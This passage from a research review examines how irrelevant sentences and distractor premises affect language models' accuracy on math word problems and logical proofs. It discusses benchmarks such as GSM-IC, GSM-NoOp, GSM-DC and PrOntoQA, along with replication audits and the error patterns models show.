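|---|---|---|
| Applies to Mara, but leads to a dead end | Every careful person is punctual. | Every careful person keeps secrets. |
| Shares a predicate with the proof, but never applies | Every careful sailor is punctual. | Every careful sailor keeps secrets. |
| Shares no predicate and never applies | Every sailor is punctual. | Every sailor keeps secrets. |

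Comparing the two columns within a row would show the effect of resemblance, because both allow the same inferences. Comparing the first two rows would show whether a rule that applies but doesn't help the proof does more harm than one that only looks applicable. Comparing the last two rows would show whether sharing a predicate matters when neither rule can be used. If resemblance did harm only in the first row, similar wording would probably be harmful mainly because it leads models to make valid but unhelpful inferences.

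Every problem should appear in all six versions, with the same number of distractors in the same positions. The designer would need to repeat the new predicates equally often in each version to avoid clues from word frequency. The designer could use a sentence embedding model to check that resemblance differs between the columns but not between the rows. Two more versions, one without distractors and one with filler of equal length, would show how much harm each kind of rule does overall.

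Testing the strongest models would require a large sample. If a model's error rate rose from 2% to 3%, an experiment with separate problems for each version would need about 3,800 problems per version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Using the same problems in every version would reduce that number. Proof efficiency would probably reveal differences sooner than accuracy, since a model that almost always answers correctly can still waste steps on irrelevant premises. The model would have to write its proof in a form that a program can check, which QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 failed to do in the word-problem study.

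## Do irrelevant details in word problems mislead models, or are they ambiguous?

Some added details mislead models, and others are ambiguous. Plainly irrelevant sentences misled a leading model of 2022, but the best-known drops in accuracy come from a 2024 benchmark whose added clauses a sensible reader might think relevant. In formal deduction, a program can prove that a premise is irrelevant, but someone has to judge whether a detail in a word problem matters, and a model's answer may reflect a different reading.

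The three main benchmarks on this question are named after GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations.

### GSM-IC: one added sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 GSM8K problems and inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question. In one of them, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. The added sentence, "Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day," doesn't change the answer, which is that she needs to buy 8 more tickets.

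The sentences came from templates that varied three features:

- **Topic.** The sentence about the bus station counts as on-topic because it is about riding. An off-topic sentence gives somebody's shoe size.
- **Names.** The person is either connected to a character in the problem, like Jeanne's neighbor, or a stranger such as Ada or Jack.
- **Size of the number.** A number is "in range" if it is within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution.

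The combinations produced 58,052 problems. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not change the solution. They then tested code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, on a sample of 4,000. The table gives the model's answer accuracy in per cent for four prompting methods.

| Prompt | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence | Every version right |
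|---|---|---|---|
| One example solved step by step | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6.0 |
| One example split into smaller questions | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18.0 |
| One example solved by a Python program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 5.0 |
| "Let's think step by step", no example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 1.0 |

The last column counts an original problem as solved only if the model got every version of it right. The sample has about 40 versions of each problem, so this is a very strict standard. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each version right would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

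The drop from 95.0% to 72.4% probably overstates the harm too. Shi and colleagues used only problems that at least one prompting method had solved. On GSM8K problems not selected this way, the same step-by-step prompt scored 60.3%. So some of the 100 problems were probably near the limit of the model's ability, and almost any change in wording might have turned a right answer into a wrong one. A control with a harmless rewording would have shown how often this happened.

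Comparing kinds of added sentence avoids this difficulty because every kind was added to the same 100 problems. With the step-by-step prompt, accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence was on-topic and 80.7% when it was off-topic. Names mattered less (68.3% for a connected person, 76.6% for a stranger), and the size of the number mattered least (70.2% in range, 74.6% out of range). Topic also had a large effect with the other two prompts that contained an example. Resemblance to the problem therefore lowered accuracy, even though the added sentences were far too simple to start a chain of inferences.

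A model can go wrong without using the irrelevant number. In another problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar and each bar lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added detail is that Maria's neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. When prompted to split the problem into smaller questions, the model used the 10 in its calculation and answered $960. When prompted to reason step by step, it left out the 10 but answered $96, the price of twelve bars, as if each bar lasted one month.

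Shi and colleagues also tried telling the model, "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." This raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8% with the step-by-step prompt, from 77.5% to 80.6% with the prompt that split up the problem, and from 54.4% to 56.7% with the programming prompt. The instruction made little difference on ordinary GSM8K problems. Using an example that contained an irrelevant sentence helped about as much as the instruction, raising step-by-step accuracy to 76.8%.

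Ambiguity is a poor explanation for these errors. Hardly anyone would think that a neighbor's trip to the bus station affects how many tickets Jeanne needs. If ambiguity about whether to use the extra sentence had caused the errors, telling the model it could ignore that sentence should have recovered more than 5 of the 23 lost points, although a model this old may not have followed instructions well.

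A majority vote provides better evidence. Shi and colleagues sampled 20 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, which raised the step-by-step score to 88.1%. A model that consistently read the added sentence as relevant would give the same wrong answer most of the time, so voting would not help. Most of the errors were apparently slips that the model made on only some attempts.

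### GSM-NoOp: a clause that seems to matter

In October 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, reported much larger drops. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. For a variant called GSM-NoOp, they added statements that seem relevant but have no effect on the answer. (A "no-op" is a computer instruction that does nothing.)

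In the main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The table compares answer accuracy, in per cent, with and without the added statements.

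| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | −62.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | −58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | −56.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | −37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | −31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | −28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | −15.3 |

The paper's headline drop of up to 65% is Phi-3-mini's fall of 65.7 percentage points from its score of 83.7% on the original GSM8K. GSM-Symbolic is a better baseline because it shares its templates with GSM-NoOp.

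Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. On this account, a model copies the operations from similar problems in its training data without working out what the new statements mean. It subtracts when a problem mentions some unusual fruit, and it multiplies whenever the word "discount" appears, regardless of context. Ordinary training problems contain only the information their solutions need, so a model could learn to turn every number into an operation.

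They supported this claim with two more tests. In one, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question with different numbers and no irrelevant clause. These examples showed the correct method, yet some models' scores barely changed. Others did much better, including some that were weaker on GSM8K. In the other, the prompt contained eight GSM-NoOp problems based on different questions, with solutions that ignored the added statement. Llama 3 8B's accuracy stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly.

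The first test is weak evidence of pattern matching, because a reader who thinks the small kiwis shouldn't count will see the new question as different from the eight examples and deliberately change the method. The second test is stronger evidence, because its examples show that such details don't affect the answer, and a reader who was only unsure of the convention could learn it from them. But Mirzadeh and colleagues report this test only for two small models, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o or o1-preview would have learned the convention.

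Most statistical criticism of *GSM-Symbolic* concerns a different claim, that accuracy falls when only names and numbers change. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested it on 20 open-weight models and found a significant change in only eight. The new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the significant results. They did not examine GSM-NoOp. Larger numbers are unlikely to explain the drops in accuracy on GSM-NoOp, because the problems with and without the added statements share their templates. Those drops, of 30 to 60 points over 5,000 problems, are also too large to be chance.

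GPT-4o lost 32 points on GSM-NoOp, more than the far weaker code-davinci-002 lost on GSM-IC with any of the four prompts. Either GSM-NoOp's statements were much more distracting, or some of them were not clearly irrelevant.

### The argument from conversation

People generally assume that a speaker mentions a detail for a reason. The philosopher Paul Grice made "be relevant" one of the basic rules of cooperative conversation, and listeners rely on it to work out what a speaker means. School maths encourages the same assumption, since most problems contain exactly the numbers needed to solve them. Someone told that five kiwis were small may therefore decide that the small ones aren't supposed to count.

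If the models were doing this, the answer 185 is a guess about what the questioner wants rather than a failure of reasoning. The added clause would then not be a distractor, because its ambiguity would leave the question without a single correct answer.

The wording of GSM-NoOp makes this objection plausible. The three GSM-NoOp problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues print connect the irrelevant detail to the calculation with "but", "assuming" and "if", words that normally signal that a detail matters. GSM-IC instead puts its irrelevant information in a separate sentence, usually about a different person.

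The most ambiguous problem is the one that contains an "if" condition. Someone buys 10 loaves of sourdough at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". A donation doesn't change what the food cost, so the intended answer is $60. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini compared only the food that was left and answered $39. But an "if" condition normally affects the answer, and a reader could reasonably suppose that the question is about the food that is kept.

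The problem that uses the word "assuming" is less ambiguous. Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75, 10 notebooks at $11 and a ream of paper at $19. The question is how much Liam should pay *now*, assuming that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. The prices given are the current ones, so the answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. It is hard to find a reading of the question that makes this correct.

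The kiwi problem is also fairly clear, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. Ambiguity might therefore explain some, but not all, of the drop on GSM-NoOp. Finding out how much would require checking the added statements one at a time.

### A replication with audited clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues released GSM-Symbolic but not GSM-NoOp, so nobody outside the team could check its statements. A 2026 replication required new ones, and Benjamin Sturgeon published the resulting dataset on Hugging Face.

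Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one distractor clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, using the three published GSM-NoOp examples as a guide. GPT-5.5 then labeled each of the 945 usable clauses as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It labeled only 117 (12.4%) truly irrelevant, even though Opus had instructions to avoid ambiguity.

One clause that passed offers a 15% discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem about a smaller purchase. Another adds that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, which doesn't change the number of children. One rejected clause gives an item's price last month as €12, which leaves two possible prices. Another adds that a review reclassified three of Qasim's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which would lower Qasim's score and probably make the original answer wrong.

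The replication team tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the unfiltered problems, accuracy fell about as steeply as in the original study. On the 117 problems with truly irrelevant clauses, it fell by zero to two points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

The result for GPT-4o is the most informative because the original study also tested that model. Newer models might have lost less because they are better at maths, but that can't explain a change in GPT-4o's results. If GPT-4o had lost 32 points on the filtered problems, as it did on GSM-NoOp, it would have made about 37 extra errors in 117 problems. Its drop on the unfiltered set must have depended on which clauses were added, not just on the presence of extra information.

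Does this show that ambiguity caused the original drops? The replication has several weaknesses, and some matter more than others.

The two audits differed on which clauses were irrelevant. Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses, three times as many as GPT-5.5, and the kappa score for the two audits was only 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of this disagreement may be a difference in strictness. If kappa was calculated on the choice between keeping and rejecting a clause, its maximum was about 0.40, because one auditor kept three times as many clauses as the other. A score of 0.32 would then mean that Claude Opus also kept about 100 of the 117 clauses that GPT-5.5 kept. The drops were indistinguishable from zero under either audit, so the main result does not depend on which audit was right.

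A more serious worry is that the filter removed the hardest distractors along with the ambiguous clauses. A tempting distractor usually concerns the quantity the question asks about, which also makes an auditor suspect that it matters. The remaining clauses, such as the one about siblings, may be easy to dismiss. The lenient audit kept about 340 clauses and there was still no detectable drop, which is somewhat reassuring. The discount on anchors is also a fair test, because a model has to determine that the purchase is too small to qualify.

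The auditors were themselves language models, which makes the argument partly circular. If a type of clause misleads both the auditor and the models being tested, the auditor will label such clauses ambiguous or relevant and remove them. The models will then do well on the remaining problems whether ambiguity or distraction caused their errors. Human readers would be better auditors. If almost everyone ignores a clause but models use it in the calculation, it is a real distractor, however another model labels it. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children, and even some adults, worse at solving problems, so human answers would not be a perfect standard either. None of the three benchmarks reports human performance on the same problems.

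We also don't know how closely the new clauses match the old ones. The replication team argues that they must be similar because they caused similar drops before filtering. But the two drops could have different causes. If many of the new clauses changed the answer, as the one about Qasim's baskets seems to, models lost points for correct answers. The hidden GSM-NoOp statements may have changed the answer less often.

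Finally, the filtered sample is small. An accuracy of 95% on 117 problems has a margin of error of about four points, so truly irrelevant clauses might still lower these models' accuracy by a few points. On formal deduction, distractors lower the strongest models' accuracy by a point or two, and the replication could not have detected a loss that small.

Ambiguous or faulty clauses probably explain much of GPT-4o's drop on GSM-NoOp. The evidence is weaker for models like Phi-3-mini, which fell to 18% accuracy, because the replication did not test them. Small models from the same year also lost accuracy on Opedal and colleagues' word problems, where the irrelevant premises were not ambiguous. Such models' errors on GSM-NoOp may therefore come both from being misled by irrelevant details and from ambiguous or faulty clauses.

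Designers can also make a distractor tempting but clearly irrelevant. *DAGGER* (2026), a benchmark of maths word problems, includes numbers about the same type of object but a different person or place. Other items test whether a model understands that an event was canceled, denied or hypothetical. In the kiwi problem, a designer could add "Oliver planned to pick 20 more on Monday but stayed at home." A model might add the 20, even though the sentence makes clear that Oliver never picked them.

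### GSM-DC: a graph decides what is relevant

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, avoided the need for human judgment by generating each problem from a graph. (This is a different team from the one that tested o4-mini on medical axioms.) Each node of the graph is a quantity, and an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second is calculated from the first. In their benchmark, GSM-DC, a program creates a problem as follows:

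1. It generates a graph in which no quantity depends on itself, even indirectly.
2. It puts the quantities in an order where each comes after the ones it depends on, and extracts the path that leads to the answer.
3. It picks a chosen number of quantities that are not on this path and adds them to the problem as distractors.
4. It gives each distractor either a plain number or a formula based on quantities already in the graph.
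5. It turns the graph into sentences with templates and shuffles them.

One of their problems, slightly reworded, has three needed statements:

- Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets.
- Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets.
- Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets.

The question is how many Meat Markets Arts Campus has. One distractor gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on Engineering Campus as a plain number, which the solution never uses. Another defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets on Arts Campus as the sum of the three quantities above. A model can calculate this sum correctly, but it doesn't help answer the question.

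The distractors can't change the answer because every new arrow leads to a distractor, so no needed quantity depends on one. Adding a logical rule that defines a new predicate is safe for the same reason.

An added detail may change the answer when a question asks for the total of a whole category, such as all the animals in an enclosure. The instructions tell the model to assume that anything not mentioned doesn't exist, so if a problem mentions only salamanders, an added sentence about newts in the same enclosure would change the total. The published algorithm has no separate step to prevent this, so whether it can happen depends on which unused quantities the generator can choose.

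An automatic checker scores each solution in three ways:

- *Step accuracy* requires every equation to be arithmetically correct and to use only quantities that the model has already defined.
- *Path accuracy* requires the model to include every needed dependency and no extraneous quantities, but it allows mistakes in arithmetic.
- *Answer accuracy* requires only the correct final answer.

Yang, Huang and colleagues describe path accuracy as a looser version of step accuracy, so a solution with the wrong path apparently fails both. The checker has a category of error messages for quantities that exist in the problem but are not required. A model that calculated the number of Seafood Supermarkets would therefore probably fail both measures even if its final answer was right. This makes step accuracy stricter than proof accuracy and closer to a test of perfect proof efficiency.

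### What fifteen distractors did

Yang, Huang and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok-3-Beta, on problems with 2 to 5 reasoning steps and 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. The prompt contained five solved examples and a background section that listed the relevant dependencies.

Step accuracy fell as distractors increased. On problems with five steps, Grok-3-Beta scored 43% with one distractor and 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1 scored 26% and 2%. Both models lost 24 percentage points, but GPT-4.1 lost a much larger share of its initial score. With 100 problems per condition, either drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

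The low scores with a single distractor need explaining, because five-step problems are not hard for models that solve almost all of GSM8K. One cause may be the unusual arithmetic. To keep numbers small, GSM-DC works modulo 5, replacing every result with its remainder after division by 5. Arts Campus therefore has 1 Meat Market instead of 16, and 3 − 4 equals 4. In an example from Yang, Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini chose every quantity correctly but got the wrong answer because it calculated 3 − 4 as 0, an error unrelated to distraction.

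Arithmetic modulo 5 leaves only five possible answers, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. Yang, Huang and colleagues report that answer accuracy stayed relatively high as distractors increased, and attribute this to the strict format of the solutions. Lucky guesses may also have contributed, and so may solutions that reached the right answer despite including an unnecessary calculation.

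Yang, Huang and colleagues did not test the six models without distractors, so we can see the effect of going from one distractor to fifteen, but not the effect of adding the first one, which GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp measure. They also did not control for length, so some of the drop may come from having fourteen more sentences to read. They left reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 for future work, which limits what we can conclude about current systems.

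They also fitted a formula to the results, in which the error rate is proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors and δ measures how sensitive the model is to them. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rose from about 0.11 for two-step problems to about 0.49 for five-step ones. Taken literally, this means distractors would do more harm in longer solutions, since doubling their number would multiply the error rate by 1.08 at two steps and by 1.40 at five.

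This power law should not be taken too literally. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's error rate in step accuracy rose from 57% with one distractor to 81% with fifteen, a factor of 1.4. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply it by 3.8, giving an impossible error rate of more than 200%. The measured rise implies an exponent of only about 0.13. The published exponents may refer to one of the other two scores, but the formula would still fail for large numbers of distractors, since no error rate can exceed 100%. It also can't replace the missing baseline, because it predicts no errors when there are no distractors, which is implausible for models that struggle with arithmetic modulo 5.

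### Training on GSM-DC

The training experiments do include problems without distractors. Yang, Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 30,000 problems with 2 to 15 steps. They compared training sets with no distractors, few, a moderate number, many, and a mixture. "Many" meant at least five distractors in a two-step problem and at least three in a fifteen-step one. The table gives step accuracy in per cent.

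| Distractors in training | 2–15 steps, no distractors | 2–15 steps, with distractors | Change in points | 16–22 steps, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.95 | 35.91 | −46.0 | 13.19 |
| Few | 67.33 | 64.79 | −2.5 | 6.90 |
| Moderate | 69.39 | 65.79 | −3.6 | 7.23 |
| Many | 82.30 | 77.95 | −4.4 | 18.57 |
| Mixture | 78.09 | 73.23 | −4.9 | 15.33 |

The model trained without distractors lost 46 points when they appeared in the test. Ambiguity is an unlikely cause, because the distractors state exact relations between named quantities. More likely, the model had learned to treat every sentence as necessary, because every sentence in its 30,000 training problems was.

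This is close to what Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed for larger models, and it also resembles the argument from conversation. In both explanations, the model treats every detail as relevant. They differ on whether the text still determines the answer. In GSM-DC it does, so a model that treats every detail as relevant makes a mistake, however natural that assumption may be. In the question about donated loaves, the assumption is part of how an ordinary reader would interpret the text.

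Most of the small model's errors came from choosing the wrong quantities. When it was trained without distractors and tested with them, it followed the right path in 41.3% of problems, and in 35.9% it also got all the arithmetic right. So about 13% of the solutions with a correct path contained an arithmetic error. After training with distractors, that share was 2%. Yang, Huang and colleagues conclude that distractors disrupt calculation as well as the choice of path.

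Training with many distractors gave the best results in every accuracy column, including on problems without distractors. Training with few or a moderate number made the model more consistent but lowered its score on problems without distractors by more than 12 points. This is puzzling, because in the "few" category, problems with eleven or more steps contained no distractors. The difference may partly reflect chance variation between training runs, so the ranking of the five training sets needs confirmation, preferably with a larger model.

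Updating all the model's weights worked better than LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, though the gap was narrower when the training problems contained distractors. None of the training sets prepared the model well for longer problems. Even after training with many distractors, its step accuracy fell from 77.95% on problems of the lengths it had trained on to 18.57% on those with 16 to 22 steps.

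Yang, Huang and colleagues improved this score by adding a search. At each step, the model generated several ways to continue, and a second model scored them and kept the most promising. They had trained the second model on solutions in which a program marked the first mistake, counting any use of an irrelevant quantity as a mistake. For the model trained with many distractors, the search raised step accuracy on the longer problems from 18.57% to 24.17%, but it added only 1.5 points on problems of familiar length.

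## Where in a proof do models go wrong?

When a problem contains distractors, models mostly fail in four ways. They take a valid but useless step, apply a rule whose condition is unmet, bring in world knowledge, or stop too early and answer Unknown. In 2022, failed proofs usually first went wrong at a useless step. Newer reasoning models solve short proofs with distractors almost perfectly, but on long ones they often overlook a premise and stop too early.

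### Four failures

Suppose a designer adds three rules to the problem about whether Mara keeps records:

- Every careful person is punctual.
- Every punctual person drinks tea.
- Every librarian keeps records.

The table shows how a model might commit each failure.

| Failure | What the model writes | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid but useless step | Mara is careful, so she is punctual, so she drinks tea. | A guess |
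| Unmet condition | Every librarian keeps records, so Mara does. | True |
| World knowledge | Archivists look after records for a living, so Mara keeps them. | True |
| Stopping too early | Mara is careful, but no rule says what careful people keep. | Unknown |

Two of these failures still produce the correct answer, True, so answer accuracy doesn't detect them. A designer can expose the use of world knowledge by replacing the last needed rule with "No careful person keeps records", which makes the correct answer False. A model that relies on background facts about archivists will still answer True. Stopping too early is also hard to detect, because it gives the correct answer on problems labeled Unknown.

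A model can also invent a fact to meet a condition that the problem leaves unmet. If it writes "Mara is a librarian" without support from the problem, its next step is valid but relies on an invented premise. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) reports that some models fabricated premises, apparently to force a valid inference, when they had to select premises for syllogisms (arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C"). The study counts these errors separately from selecting unnecessary premises, which still leaves a valid proof available.

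Models often write proof steps that they can identify as invalid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models wrote proofs containing local errors, then rejected the same inferences when given them in isolation. Such a model can judge a single inference correctly but does not apply the same rule consistently when writing a whole proof.

### Proof as search

A proof starts from a known statement, such as "Mara is an archivist," and applies rules until it reaches the statement to be proved, such as "Mara keeps records." Each rule works in one direction, from its condition to its consequence. The solver has to find a sequence of rules that reaches the conclusion without getting stuck on rules that lead elsewhere.

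*Forward chaining* starts from the facts and applies every rule whose condition holds. *Backward chaining* starts from the goal, finds the rules that would yield it, and turns their conditions into new goals. According to *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025), language models that reason step by step mainly work forwards.

Distractors multiply the inferences available to forward chaining. Suppose a proof takes five steps and every property Mara acquires satisfies the conditions of three rules, each leading to a different new property. Three inferences are available from the starting fact, nine from their results, and 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 within five steps, though the proof needs only five. If the two useless rules at each stage led nowhere further, the total would be 15, so a distractor enlarges the search much more when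 other distractors continue its chain.

The larger total requires a problem with 363 rules, because each rule yields only one conclusion about Mara. Twenty simple distractor rules can therefore add at most twenty useless inferences about her, and a computer program could try them all in an instant. A model that writes a single chain and never goes back has a harder task, because it must choose correctly at every step. If it chose at random among three rules at each step, it would complete the five-step proof once in 243 attempts on average, or once in 32 with two rules at each step.

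Backward chaining has the same problem when several rules share a conclusion. A solver would face 363 new goals within five steps if three rules could establish each goal and each rule had one condition. If each rule had two conditions, the total would be 9,330, because the solver would have to establish both.

Many distractors enlarge the search in only one direction. Forward chaining can apply "Every careful person is punctual" to no use, but backward chaining never reaches it, because punctuality doesn't help establish that Mara keeps records. "Every librarian keeps records" creates a useless goal for backward chaining, but forward chaining never applies it, because Mara is not known to be a librarian. Automated provers exploit this difference through magic set transformation, and McGinness and Baumgartner taught the method to language models in prompts. The solver first works backwards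 to collect the rules that could bear on the question, then works forwards using only those rules. In Mara's case, the backward pass leaves out the rules about punctuality and tea, and the forward pass never uses the one about librarians.

### A simple error model

Suppose each step is wrong with probability e, independently of earlier steps, and the model never corrects a mistake. A proof of d steps then succeeds with probability (1 − e)^d. If e = 0.05 and d = 10, this is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so a model that gets 95% of its steps right would fail on about 40% of ten-step proofs.

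This model also shows why distractors might do more harm in longer proofs. If they raise e from 0.01 to 0.02, success on a five-step proof falls from 95% to 90%, but success on a twenty-step proof falls from 82% to 67%. GPT-4o's results on ProverQA had this pattern, as distractions lowered its accuracy more on problems that took more steps. The formula also never predicts an error rate above 100%, unlike the power law fitted to GSM-DC.

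The assumption that mistakes are never corrected does not hold for models that backtrack. If a model corrects 80% of its wrong steps, the effective error rate per step falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and success on a ten-step proof rises from 60% to 90%.

How often a model can repair a mistake probably depends on the kind of mistake. A model that follows the rules about punctuality and tea runs out of rules before reaching the goal, which is a sign that it should go back. A model that treats Mara as a librarian reaches the goal at once, so it gets no such sign. Overlooking a needed rule is also hard to notice, because the problem then looks the same as one whose answer really is Unknown.

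### PrOntoQA and the greedy reasoner

Saparov and He designed PrOntoQA so that a program could find the exact step where a proof went wrong. Their generator creates a chain of 3 to 10 concepts, linked by statements such as "every cat is a carnivore" and "every carnivore is a mammal", and gives some concepts properties. It picks a starting concept and moves up the chain for one, three or five steps to produce a proof. A simple grammar turns the logic into English, and a program uses the same grammar to turn the model's sentences into logic.

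The program then checks whether each sentence follows from earlier ones, whether it skips any inferences, and whether it belongs to the reference proof. It marks a step as misleading if the step's premises belong to that proof but its conclusion does not.

In September 2022, Saparov and He gave InstructGPT 400 problems per condition, each preceded by eight solved examples. On five-step problems with invented words, 93.2% of its steps were valid. When a proof failed, its first departure from the reference proof was usually a misleading step. In smaller GPT-3 models, the first departure was more likely to be an invalid or skipped step. InstructGPT could generally apply a rule, but it chose badly when several rules applied. It sometimes returned to the right path after a misleading step, though this became less likely the longer it stayed off that path.

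The failed proofs that Saparov and He print suggest a more specific habit of moving from one concept to the next even when the proof needs a property. In the problem about whether Alex is hot, one rule of each kind applies at every step. The first four steps require the next concept and the fifth requires the property, but InstructGPT moved to the next concept all five times. It made the same mistake at the same point in a problem about whether Polly is angry. Because this habit produces correct steps until the last one, it could be mistaken for good planning.

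If that habit is common, the simple error model is wrong about how errors are spread over the steps, as well as about corrections. InstructGPT's proof accuracy was 54.5% on five-step problems with the rules in reverse order. If the errors were spread evenly, the error rate per step, e, would be about 0.11, and accuracy on ten-step proofs would be about 30%. If they all occurred at the final turn, accuracy on ten-step proofs would still be about 55%. Overall accuracy at a single depth is not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

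The errors were also more systematic than those in GSM-IC, where a majority vote recovered most of the lost accuracy. Saparov and He sampled 40 proofs for each of 100 problems and chose the one with the most combined support, but accuracy rose only to 56%. In the problem about Polly, InstructGPT gave one wrong proof a higher average probability than the right one. Its accuracy was 55% when the examples it was shown explored a wrong branch and then returned. With only 100 problems, neither result rules out an improvement of several points.

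World knowledge helped InstructGPT when the premises matched that knowledge. With true statements about real animals, its accuracy did not fall as proofs lengthened from three to five steps, partly because it could use that knowledge to skip steps. With false statements such as "All mammals are cats", it did slightly worse than with invented words. DeepSeek-V3.2's errors on QMFOLBench's mathematical problems show that outside knowledge can still interfere with a recent model's deductions.

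### What newer models do

The best newer models can solve PrOntoQA problems even when the statements in them are false. McGinness and Baumgartner tested leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on 300 problems with false statements and distractors. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from the June 2025 group, scored nearly 100%. The problems had at most three steps, so they were easier than the five-step ones that InstructGPT failed on.

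In some settings, models now have more trouble carrying out proof steps than choosing them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou used a proof checker that tolerates small notation errors and identifies the first substantive one. They found that leading models often had a good overall strategy but executed it unreliably. The models had to write their proofs in a formal language learned from the prompt, which may have made execution harder than in English.

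Models still fail at planning when the branches are long enough. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, asked models for only the next step of a proof when several rules applied to the starting fact. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly how far a solver must explore the branches before it knows which one leads to the goal. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy began to collapse at a lookahead between 10 and 64. At 300 and above, o3 did about as well as random guessing, which succeeds half the time with two branches and a quarter of the time with four. Greater lookahead also means more rules to read, so these results don't show whether the models failed because of the planning or the longer input.

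Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's reasoning on very large maps written as lists of numbered connections. They examined 20 cases where R1 wrongly reported that no route existed. In 15 of them, it had overlooked a listed connection partway along the route, and in the other 5 it had missed a whole branch at the start. It usually then continued correctly along the wrong branch. In 16 of 20 other cases where it gave an incorrect route, it had invented a connection. R1's errors therefore came mainly from missing and invented premises, rather than from misleading steps like InstructGPT's.

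Models were already stopping proofs too early in 2022, when *FaiRR* classified 50 errors from each of two systems trained to write proofs one step at a time. Early stops accounted for 80% of the errors by the paper's own system and 50% of those by ProofWriter.

The same failure appears in much stronger models when proofs are long. In the Prolog benchmark by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, half the queries at each depth are provable, but beyond depth 10 Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable". GPT-5.5 showed this bias less strongly and was the most accurate model, though its accuracy fell to 67% at depth 20.

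Models often gave bad reasons for correct "unprovable" answers. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 queries, but only 34 of its reasoning summaries identified the missing fact. Another 21 named as missing a fact that the program could prove. A summary may leave out some of the model's reasoning, but even DeepSeek-V4-Pro's full reasoning named the missing fact in only 11% of its correct rejections.

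In the main version of this benchmark, a provable query needs every fact and rule in its program, so distractors cannot explain a model's errors on these queries. A model that answers Unknown more often when the program includes distractors may therefore be reacting to the amount of material it has to track, rather than being misled by a distractor. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to check whether the model followed a distractor before it stopped.

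### A graduate economics exam

Errors early in a solution can be hard to see in the finished answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 language models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without a red herring (the study's term for a distractor). The prompt asked for an explanation in half the trials. Each model answered every version five times, which produced 45,402 scored responses.

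Another language model, Grok 4.3, graded the responses against full solutions. A second judge agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample. The table gives the share of responses that met each standard when the prompt asked for an explanation.

| Standard | Without red herring | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 0.622 | 0.491 |
| Reasoning correct | 0.579 | 0.459 |
| Explanation given | 0.932 | 0.924 |
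| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 0.859 | 0.846 |

The red herring lowered the share of responses with correct reasoning by 12 percentage points, but the models still gave explanations, and their answers still usually followed from those explanations. The responses also did not get detectably longer, which might have happened if the models had tried more approaches.

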